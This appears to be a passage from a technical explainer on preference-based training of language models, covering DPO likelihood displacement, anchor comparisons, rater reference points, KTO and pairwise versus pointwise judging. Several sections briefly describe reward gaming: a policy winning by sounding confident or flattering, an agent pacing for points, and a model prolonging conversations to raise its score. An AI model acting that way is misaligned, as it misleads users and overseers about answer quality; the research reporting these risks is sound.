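In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma 2 2B to name a favorite color, using either a reward model or a method that aims for a maximal lottery. Two fifths of the simulated raters ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the rest ranked blue first, then red, then green. When the data contained only red and blue, both methods taught the model to answer "blue". After green was added, the model trained with a reward model switched to "red", while the one trained toward a maximal lottery still answered "blue". When the majority's preferences formed a cycle, the model trained toward a maximal lottery named each color about a third of the time, and the one trained with a reward model always named green.

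Gölz and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries achieve the lowest possible distortion, about β/2, however the developer draws the pairs and however close the policy has to stay to the reference model. Exact copies of an answer do not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can, because a tiny majority for one version can change which answer wins.

Maximal lotteries would not help the low-income students, because most users would still prefer to read about something else. Halpern and colleagues argue that this kind of problem should be solved by collecting more information. With only one comparison per rater, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell them apart.

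## Which answer the response is paired with

Some training methods compare an answer with one other answer at a time instead of with a group's mean. The other answer can be a rejected one from a preference dataset, or a fixed one that a judge compares with every new answer. In both cases, the choice of comparison answer can change which behavior training reinforces.

### Direct preference optimization

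Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on labeled pairs without first fitting a reward model. For each pair it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and a larger β keeps the trained policy closer to π_ref. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β · log(π / π_ref) in place of the score. The substitution works because the best policy for scores r, under a penalty of strength β for leaving the reference policy, gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). Solving for r gives β · log(π / π_ref) plus an offset. The offset is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the loss takes the difference between two answers' scores.

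Each update moves the parameters in the direction

∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)

The reference policy affects only the size of this step. Pairs whose gap has already widened since the start of training count for less.

The loss depends on how much the chosen answer's probability has changed relative to the rejected answer's, not on how probable either one is. Suppose β is 1, the chosen answer's probability falls from 20% to 10%, and the rejected answer's falls from 10% to 1%. The loss improves from 0.69 to 0.18, even though the policy now produces the chosen answer half as often.

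### How both answers can lose probability

A DPO update doesn't always make the chosen answer more probable, though it would if each answer had its own adjustable number. A language model calculates each token's logit by multiplying that token's vector with an internal state that summarizes the text so far. Training on a pair of single-token answers shifts this state by a multiple of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which also changes the logits of all other tokens.

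Suppose each token's vector is a single number for how strongly the token expresses disagreement, with 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" shifts the state in the direction 2 − 3 = −1, toward agreement. A shift of 0.5 in that direction changes the logits by −1.5 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes".

| | Start | After a shift of 0.5 | After a shift of 1 |
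|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 85% | 66% | 24% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| "Yes" | 5% | 29% | 75% |
| Ratio of "No" to "Never" | 8.5 | 14 | 23 |

The ratio keeps rising, so the loss keeps falling even as probability shifts to "Yes". In a real network the token vectors also change, which pushes the chosen token's probability up, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

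In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed that training a model to prefer one answer over another can lower the preferred answer's probability, which they call likelihood displacement. They trained models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39% and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never". When they trained the same model to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this did no harm because other spellings such as "yes" gained instead.

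For longer answers, they measure similarity by adding up the model's internal states over each answer, giving H₊ for the chosen answer and H₋ for the rejected one, and calculating

H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

A higher value means that lowering the rejected answer's probability is more likely to lower the chosen one's too. In models trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen answers lost more probability when the set's value was higher, and gained probability when it was low. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the effect.

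### Two refusals in a pair

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge labeled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
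|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates were measured on the training prompts, so the failure is not misgeneralization. The labels never favored a harmful answer over a refusal, but most pairs contained no harmful answer for training to make less likely. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, also lowered refusal rates.

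To prevent this, the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, using a length-corrected version of the measure. Without the correction, pairs with a long rejected answer tend to score higher. Training on the filtered pairs raised refusal rates above their starting level. Adding an ordinary imitation term for the chosen answers also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back, so the method discards at least 85% of the data. It is more likely to keep pairs that combine a refusal with a harmful answer.

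### Work since 2024

Later studies also find that the chosen answer often loses probability, but they don't find that safety training then backfires. *Suan* (2026) reports that DPO lowered the probability of preferred answers in safety training. The resulting models were still among the most harmless tested, but they refused too many acceptable requests and wrote worse answers. Developers therefore have to check which answers gain the lost probability.

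Proposed fixes include changing the loss (*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, 2026) and treating the chosen and rejected answers asymmetrically in models that handle images and text (*ACPO*, 2026). *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that the decline was largely absent when training included an imitation term, but did not test the same setup without that term. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after correction for multiple tests. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) objects to discarding similar pairs because they may contain useful information that DPO's loss handles badly.

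GRPO has a related problem because it also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which come from the same network as the right ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that the probability of correct answers sometimes barely rose, or fell. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives that the effect is stronger when wrong answers resemble correct ones.

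### Comparing every answer with fixed anchors

An anchor is an answer that a judge compares with each new answer to the same prompt. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, use anchors with generative reward models, which write out their reasons before naming the better of two answers. An older way to get a reward from such a judge is to take the probability it gives to its verdict. But once the judge has written out its reasons, this probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so it reveals little about how much better an answer is. RRC instead counts wins:

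reward = 0.1 · (number of anchors the answer beats)

In the main experiments, each prompt has eight anchors, and the policy, Llama 3.1 8B, writes eight answers. The table shows scores with an 8-billion-parameter judge.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
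| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins over anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins over anchors, majority of 8 verdicts | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Extra judging does not explain the whole gain. With a smaller judge and an equal number of verdicts, the probability method scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and anchors scored 35.8.

The anchors come from a fixed reference policy. Wang and colleagues argue that anchors from the current policy would improve along with it, so the same answer would receive lower and lower rewards as training continued. Any drop that all answers share is harmless, because GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. Their derivation also includes a term for the effect of each update on the anchors, but GRPO treats rewards as constants and ignores that term.

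The paper does not test the same method with anchors from the current policy. The nearest comparison is with scoring each answer by its wins against the others in its group, which come from the current policy. On AlpacaEval 2, anchors were 0.7 points better with the larger judge and 0.6 points worse with the smaller one. Anchors were also meant to reduce the number of comparisons, but comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64, while comparing the eight answers with each other takes 28.

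The choice of anchor can also change which answer gets more credit. In the earlier example, 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. If C is the anchor, B wins every comparison and A wins 55%, so training favors B. If B is the anchor, A still wins 55%, but a copy of B ties, which counts as half a win, so training favors A.

### The base model's answer as a safeguard

An anchor can also protect a quality that the main reward ignores. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to write long answers with fewer false claims. Rewarding only the share of correct claims encouraged answers that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave one sentence about him and then many correct facts about immigration law.

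They therefore added 0.1 to the reward whenever a judge preferred the new answer to the base model's answer. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. A separate judge, GPT-4o, measured the win rate against the base model.

| Reward | Correct claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Share of correct claims | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Share of correct claims, plus anchor | 68.1% | 54.4% |

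The anchor lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and brought the win rate back above 50%. When the researchers also gave a large reward for the number of correct claims, the win rate fell to 45.7% despite the anchor, so the anchor works only if its weight is high enough relative to the other rewards.

If every answer in a group beats the anchor, the bonus has no effect. This is acceptable for a safeguard, because the share of correct claims still separates the answers, and the bonus has an effect again as soon as some answers lose to the anchor.

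### When the policy outgrows its anchor

If the policy is rewarded only for beating the anchor, wins and losses work like pass/fail rewards, so a policy that always wins learns nothing more. The table is for groups of eight answers, with one comparison per answer.

| Chance of beating the anchor | Groups without a signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

Uneven win rates increase the share of groups with no signal. A policy that always wins on half of its prompts and wins 90% of the time on the rest also averages 95%, but 72% of its groups have no signal.

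The remaining signal may also be unreliable. If the judge errs in 5% of comparisons, a policy whose answers are all better than the anchor still loses 5% of the time. A third of its groups then produce updates, and all of those updates are based on the judge's mistakes.

Using eight anchors delays the problem. If all 64 comparisons were independent and the policy won 95% of them, only about 4% of groups would have no signal. But real comparisons are not independent, because similar anchors tend to lose to the same answers. Wang and colleagues found that results improved with more anchors, then leveled off or fell slightly at 256, possibly because the anchors had become redundant.

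*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) measured saturation with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. Among groups where every answer got the same score, 95.5% had all scores at or above 0.8 and 2.2% had all scores at or below 0.2, so the rubrics had mostly become too easy.

An anchor that is too strong causes the same problem, since a policy that wins against it 5% of the time loses all eight comparisons in 66% of groups. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in using anchors to rank 22 models. The strongest model, o3, beat all the others on about 500 of 750 prompts, so comparing them with o3 on those prompts could not separate them. Of all the anchors, o3 gave the ranking that agreed least with one based on all pairs, while models in the middle worked best.

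### Replacing the anchor during training

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, tested anchors of different quality when training a 7-billion-parameter model to write long texts.

| Source of the anchor | Writing score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The model's own initial answer | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available answer | 82.51 |

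The strongest anchors left the model worse than before training, which fits the argument that wins were too rare to learn from. Lei and colleagues also report that the model's own answers soon became too easy to beat, but the final score was still within 0.2 points of the best result.

One method starts each prompt with its weakest anchor and moves to the next stronger one after a win. It averaged 84.49 across three benchmarks, compared with 83.41 for training without a schedule. Because a single win replaces an anchor, a lucky verdict can make a prompt too hard.

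*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the anchor from the current policy, the option that RRC rejects. They pick one answer from each group at random and give the others +1 for beating it and −1 otherwise. They considered using good answers from earlier rounds, but expected these to become too weak as the policy improved. With their method, the average win rate stays near one half however good the policy gets. If the anchor is unusually good or bad, nearly every answer can still get the same score, so they discard a group of 16 if at least 13 answers do.

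Their model scored 3.84 on their own writing test, while a model trained using GRPO with an ordinary reward model scored 2.83 and sometimes produced gibberish. But the two runs used different judges as well as different comparisons, so the result does not show that a moving anchor is better than a fixed one. A fixed anchor may be enough for a short run in which the policy stays near its starting level, but a longer run is more likely to need replacement anchors.

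## What human raters compare behavior with

A developer chooses which anchor or group an answer is compared with, but human raters also make their own comparisons. They may judge behavior against what the learner usually does or against the best it could have done.

### The learner's recent level

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. After each step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise and treats). The researchers told them that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them what each kind of behavior looked like. A bad dog walked through the green cells, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

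The dog in fact ignored the feedback. It behaved as described for two episodes, and in the third episode every dog took the detour. The table shows the feedback for the first step of the third episode, which was the same step in all three groups.

| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers praised a step when it followed bad behavior and criticized the same step otherwise. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Fatigue could also explain that decline, but not a change from praise to criticism.

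But the results don't fit a pure comparison with the recent level. A dog that takes the detour for the third time is no worse than before, so the workers should have given that step about zero, but they gave it −18.3. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant. The workers had seen the shortest path, so they may also have compared the dog's path with it. Some may have been annoyed that the dog repeated a detour they had already criticized twice.

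### Why such feedback resembles an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues model a human trainer's feedback on an action as that action's advantage under the learner's current policy. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The 2-point action has an advantage of about +1 when the policy nearly always takes the 1-point action, and about −1 once the policy nearly always takes the 3-point action. A trainer who gives feedback this way first praises a halfway step and later criticizes it, as animal trainers do.

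Praise for the best action also shrinks as the policy takes it more often, even if the scores stay the same. If the policy takes the best action half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, its average is 2.25 points and the best action's advantage is +0.75. At 90%, with the rest split equally, the advantage is +0.15, and at 100% it is zero.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore uses the trainer's feedback in place of the advantage in the policy-gradient update. If the feedback equals the true advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum. It also converges if the trainer gives the action's full expected value, because the two differ only by a baseline that doesn't depend on the action. Real trainers can only guess the policy by watching the learner, so their feedback meets these conditions approximately at best.

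### When a mastered skill is no longer praised

Suppose a trainer teaches a robot to stop at a door and gives it +5 for each of its first ten stops. Early on, the robot also waves at the door once and receives +1. After the ten stops, the robot has mastered the skill, so the trainer no longer gives feedback.

A learner that treats feedback as reward, and silence as a reward of zero, keeps a running average for each action. After 40 stops without feedback, the average for stopping has fallen from 5 to 1. After one more, waving has the higher average, and the robot abandons the skill it had already learned. A learner that treats feedback as an advantage multiplies its update by zero when there is silence, so its policy doesn't change.

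MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a real robot with TAMER, an older method that learns to predict the feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large signal, and then taught it to drive toward the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the prediction for staying. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes an action more likely.

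COACH learned all five behaviors the researchers tried on this robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three of them. This is a demonstration rather than a controlled comparison, because the trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques COACH was designed to exploit.

Feedback relative to the learner's level also causes errors if a developer saves it for later training. Suppose raters score answers by how far they exceed the model's usual quality. In January, when the usual quality is 3, an answer of quality 5 gets +2. In June, when it is 6, an answer of quality 6 gets 0. A reward model trained on both scores learns to score the worse answer higher, and a policy trained on that reward model then receives wrong updates. If the developer had used each month's scores only to update that month's policy, the raters' shifting standard would have acted like an ordinary baseline.

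### Distance from the best possible behavior

Raters can also compare behavior with an ideal. Many reward-learning methods show people two short clips of an agent's behavior and ask which they prefer. The usual assumption is that people favor the clip with the higher total reward:

P(A beats B) = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead favor the clip with less regret, meaning the one that falls less short of the best possible decisions:

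P(A beats B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A), where regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps in the clip. V\*(s) is the best expected result from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the best expected result after taking action a there. If chance plays no part, the sum simplifies to

regret = V\*(start) − [total reward + V\*(end)]

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal, and two clips start five steps away. In the first, the agent takes two steps toward the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose each one half the time. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that people choose the first 98% of the time.

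The two models also give different results when luck is involved. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1 million, so buying it loses $1 on average. A clip of someone buying the winning ticket has a far higher total reward than a clip of them not buying a ticket. But buying has a regret of 1 whether the ticket wins or loses, while not buying has a regret of 0.

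### Evidence from human choices

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people who had learned to play a delivery game. Players gained $50 when the van reached its destination, lost $50 when it hit a sheep, and paid a small cost for each move. Removing participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The table shows how badly each model predicted these preferences, measured by the usual preference loss on data not used for fitting.

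| Model of the rater | Loss |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.69 |
| Total reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicts the choices better than total reward does, but neither model predicts them well. A loss of 0.57 means the regret model typically gave the option people chose a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing. The game was a difficult test for the regret model because the researchers designed it so that people could easily spot bad moves but not the best ones.

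The regret model, the better of the two, also needed less data. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences in the training set, its reward functions led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model's did. With 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the total-reward model, which did worse than random driving without that part.

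These results are stronger evidence that people look ahead than that they compare behavior with an ideal. If two clips start in the same state, V\*(start) cancels when the model subtracts one regret from the other, so the comparison depends only on each clip's total reward plus the value of the state where it ends. A rater who asks how well things will turn out would then make the same choices as one who measures how far the behavior falls short of the ideal.

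### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by total reward, the learned function approximates the optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), rather than a reward function. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens when an agent then maximizes the sum of these values as if they were rewards.

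With exact values, the mistake is harmless. An agent's total can never exceed zero, and it reaches zero by taking the best action every time. The agent also learns faster, because each number already reflects future reward, as a reward shaped with the potential V\* would.

But preferences between clips of equal length don't determine the exact values. Adding a constant to every step's value raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so every predicted preference stays the same. An error of this kind acts like a constant bonus or penalty per step, which makes an agent stall or quit. In the example with a penalty per step, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If the learned values are too high by 1.5, they are +1.5 and −0.5. A step away and a step back then add up to +1, so the agent can collect points forever by pacing back and forth. If the learned values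 are too low, an agent may end a task that it should have continued.

An agent that picks the action with the highest learned value in each state avoids the problem, because adding a constant to the values doesn't change which is highest. The 2023 paper compared this agent with one that treated the values as rewards and added them up, in 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds with simulated preferences. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, which agent did better depended, as predicted, on whether returning to an already visited state could earn a positive total. When the training clips included added steps after the end of the task, with a reward fixed at zero, the best action's value moved closer to zero, but some bias remained.

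Language models mostly avoid this problem because developers usually treat a reply as a single action. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt, so V\* is just another prompt-dependent offset, and the policy is trained to give the reply with the highest score. Training is therefore the same under the total reward and regret interpretations, though Knox and colleagues argue that regret is the more consistent one. The difference would matter if a developer added up a reward model's scores over a conversation. If a typical reply scored +0.5, the model could raise its total by prolonging the conversation, whether or not the user benefited.

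### Leading raters to the intended comparison

A developer can also keep its preference model and try to get raters to judge the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this with the delivery game. They displayed each clip's total reward or regret, trained people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgments by total reward, and which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage judgments by regret.

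| Method | Intended comparison | People (method / control) | Significant shift in choices | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Total reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Training | Total reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Total reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
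| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| Changing the question | Total reward | 9 / 9 | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | No | Better |

Displaying the number worked for both comparisons, but it requires already knowing the true reward function, which leaves nothing to learn from raters. Training is more practical, but the people trained to use total reward gave data that led to a worse reward function, even though they followed the model more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the constant that total-reward preferences leave undetermined.

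Training people to calculate regret did not carry over to a new game. Participants reported finding it harder to concentrate and apply what they had learned. There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained control group's choices already fit regret better than the choices of people trained on total reward fit total reward.

Changing the question had small, sometimes unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with" to get them to consider where the van ended up, including by luck. The wording instead produced a significant shift toward regret, which excludes luck.

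The evidence for training and wording is thin. The significance tests compared individual choices, but choices by the same person are not independent. With ten people per group, several hundred choices are weaker evidence than their number might suggest.

### The reference point in KTO

Some training methods include the rater's reference point in the loss function. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory holds that people experience outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly. In their experiments with gambles, the median person valued a gain of z dollars at z^0.88 and a loss of z dollars at −2.25 · z^0.88. A $100 gain is therefore worth about 58, and a $100 loss about −129.

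Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned this idea into Kahneman–Tversky optimization. Unlike DPO, KTO learns from single answers that somebody has marked as desirable or undesirable. As in DPO, an answer's implied reward depends on how much more probable it has become since the start of training:

r = log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)]

Training then maximizes the average value of the answers, where

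value of a desirable answer = σ(β · (r − z₀))

value of an undesirable answer = σ(β · (z₀ − r))

The developer can also weight the two kinds of answer differently. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over all the answers the current policy might give, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model. KTO thus assumes that a rater compares each answer with the model's typical output.

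Sampling new answers to calculate z₀ would be slow, so KTO estimates it from the training batch. It pairs each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, calculates r for these mismatched pairs, and averages the results. If four pairs give 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.2. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero instead. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but point out that a person's reference point would also be biased, toward answers they had recently judged.

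Raters supply no part of z₀. If users approve of a mediocre answer because they expected worse, training treats the answer as desirable, and z₀ does not correct for their low expectations.

KTO's reference point, z₀, also has less influence than a baseline in policy-gradient training, where raising the baseline can turn a push toward an answer into a push away from it. KTO holds z₀ fixed during each update, so it always pushes the probability of a desirable answer up and that of an undesirable answer down. The reference point affects only the size of the push, which is proportional to σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)) with u = β · (r − z₀). This factor is 0.25 when r equals z₀. With the default β of 0.1, it falls to 0.045 when r is 30 above or below z₀. Answers far from the reference point therefore have little effect on training, which helps if they are mislabeled but hurts if they are correct examples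 of something difficult.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO, no reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO, one answer from each pair | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| KTO, value function shaped as in DPO | 42.5% | 43.2% |

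Removing the reference point lowered scores by 4.0 and 3.6 points, but KTO still beat DPO comfortably without it. The shape of the value function mattered more. Ordinary tuning also had effects of this size. Raising the weight on desirable answers by a third lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 7.2 points. The results are only weak evidence that the policy's average is the right reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues even suggest setting the reference point, z₀, to zero to save computation if the model has already been trained to imitate the desirable answers.

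KTO has remained in use, for example in *MR-Align* (2025), which adapts it to make reasoning models more factual.

### Rating one answer or choosing between two

KTO succeeds with single answers, which raises the question of whether raters give better labels when they score one answer or choose between two. A rater who scores one answer has to supply the comparison from memory instead of seeing it alongside the answer.

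In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had raters score single answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. Raters also compared pairs of the same answers separately, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then checked whether the answer with the higher score also won the comparison.

| | Human raters (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
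| Formats agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One format says "equal", the other picks a winner | 45% | 49% |
| Formats pick opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats gave different results on 59.4% of pairs for humans and 58% for GPT-3.5, but most of these disagreements involve a tie in one format. Ties are common on a seven-point scale, especially when about 80% of answers score above 4. When both formats produced a winner, human raters contradicted themselves or each other about a third of the time.

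Some of this is noise. When a fourth person judged the same pairs as three others, they agreed with the group's verdict only 62.7% of the time, even though all four used the same format and a tie in one of the two verdicts counted as half an agreement. The format can also change what raters pay attention to. In one case, people who compared two answers preferred the one with more content and found the other dull, while people who rated the answers separately marked the fuller one down because it didn't follow the instructions.

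### The case against pairwise judgment

When two answers are equally good by the intended standard, comparing them directly draws attention to their other differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four Llama and Qwen models as judges. They told another model to rewrite the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering without changing the facts, and checked how often the rewritten answer won.

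| Change to the losing answer | Verdict flips, pairwise | Verdict flips, separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More long-winded | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Separate scores may flip less often partly, but not entirely, because they are less sensitive to any difference. On answers that all followed their formatting instructions perfectly, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. In another test, the researchers took an answer that broke some of its instructions and made it more assertive. Pairwise judges then preferred it to a fully compliant answer much more often than before, while the compliant answer still got the higher separate score.

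These judges were models, so the figures of 35% and 9% don't show how often people would change their minds. The figures apply directly to training in which a model compares answers and the policy is rewarded for winning. Such a policy can gain by sounding confident, and reinforcing that would be a wrong update because the signal itself favors the confident answer.

### The case for pairwise judgment

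Separate scores are comparable only if every rater uses the scale the same way. Suppose a lenient rater would give answers A and B scores of 6 and 7, and a strict rater would give them 4 and 5. Both prefer B. But if the lenient rater scores only A and the strict rater scores only B, A gets 6 and B gets 5, so the data favor A. A direct comparison avoids this because each rater applies a single standard to both answers. It also protects against raters expecting more as a model improves, since they judge both answers on the same day with the same expectations.

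Pairwise labels worked better than scores in Bansal and colleagues' training experiment. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its pairwise choices, used each to pick the best of 64 answers, and had people compare the chosen answers with a stronger model's. Answers picked at random won 33.9% of these comparisons, those picked by the score-trained model won 39.2%, and those picked by the model trained on pairwise choices won 45.1%.

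When people instead scored each answer separately, the advantage disappeared. The score-trained model then improved the win rate by 5 points and the pairwise-trained model by 4.3. Each reward model looked better when the evaluation used the same format as its training data, so a developer who trains and tests with pairwise labels may overestimate the improvement. Even so, pairwise training was clearly ahead in the pairwise evaluation and only slightly behind in the scored one. The pairwise labels also cost more, at $600 compared with $150 for the scores.

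Whether separate scores or comparisons work better therefore depends on the task. Tripathi and colleagues recommend separate scores for qualities with a clear standard, such as correctness or following instructions. Comparisons are more useful for tasks such as writing poetry, where raters can tell which of two poems is better but would struggle to say what a 5 out of 7 means.

### Options that were best in their old pair

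A comparison can still influence people's choices after the situation that prompted it has ended. Psychologists study this with slot machines that appear in fixed pairs. Suppose one pair pays $15 and $20, and another pays $30 and $36. After many rounds, the experimenter offers a new choice between the $20 machine and the $30 machine. Someone who remembers the amounts picks the $30 machine, but people often pick the $20 machine, as they would if they mainly remembered which machine paid more in its pair.

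In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) ran five such tasks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. In a typical task, a model played 15 rounds with each of four pairs and saw what both machines paid each time. It then chose between the machines in all 28 possible pairings, without learning the results. One version of the record of past payoffs listed only the amounts, and the other also stated how the amounts in each round compared. They ran each combination of task, model and version 30 times, for a total of 1,200 runs.

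The table shows how often the models picked the machine that had usually won in its old pair or group. That machine often pays more, so an ideal agent also picks it in many tests. Only a rate above the ideal agent's indicates bias.

| Task | Ideal agent | Amounts only | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 machines, some with losses | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
| 4 machines | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
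| 8 machines, payoffs spread around a mean | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| 10 machines, some in groups of three | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| 8 machines, where the usual winner can pay less on average | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |

The models showed a significant bias in two tasks when the record listed only amounts, and in four when it included comparisons. Including comparisons raised the share of correct choices from 74.6% to 81.5% in the original pairs but lowered it from 77.1% to 73.4% in the new pairings. In people, too, conditions that make the original pairs easier to learn also make the learned values less useful elsewhere.

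Hayes and colleagues could describe the models' choices well with a simple formula:

remembered value = (1 − ω) · absolute value + ω · relative value

Absolute value places a payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest payoffs seen so far in any pair. Relative value does the same within the current round, so the winner of a pair gets 1 and the loser 0. If payoffs across all machines range from $10 to $40, the $20 machine has an absolute value of 1/3 and a relative value of 1, and the $30 machine has 2/3 and 0. The agent prefers the $20 machine when ω exceeds 1/4, so a fairly small weight on relative value can produce the wrong choice.

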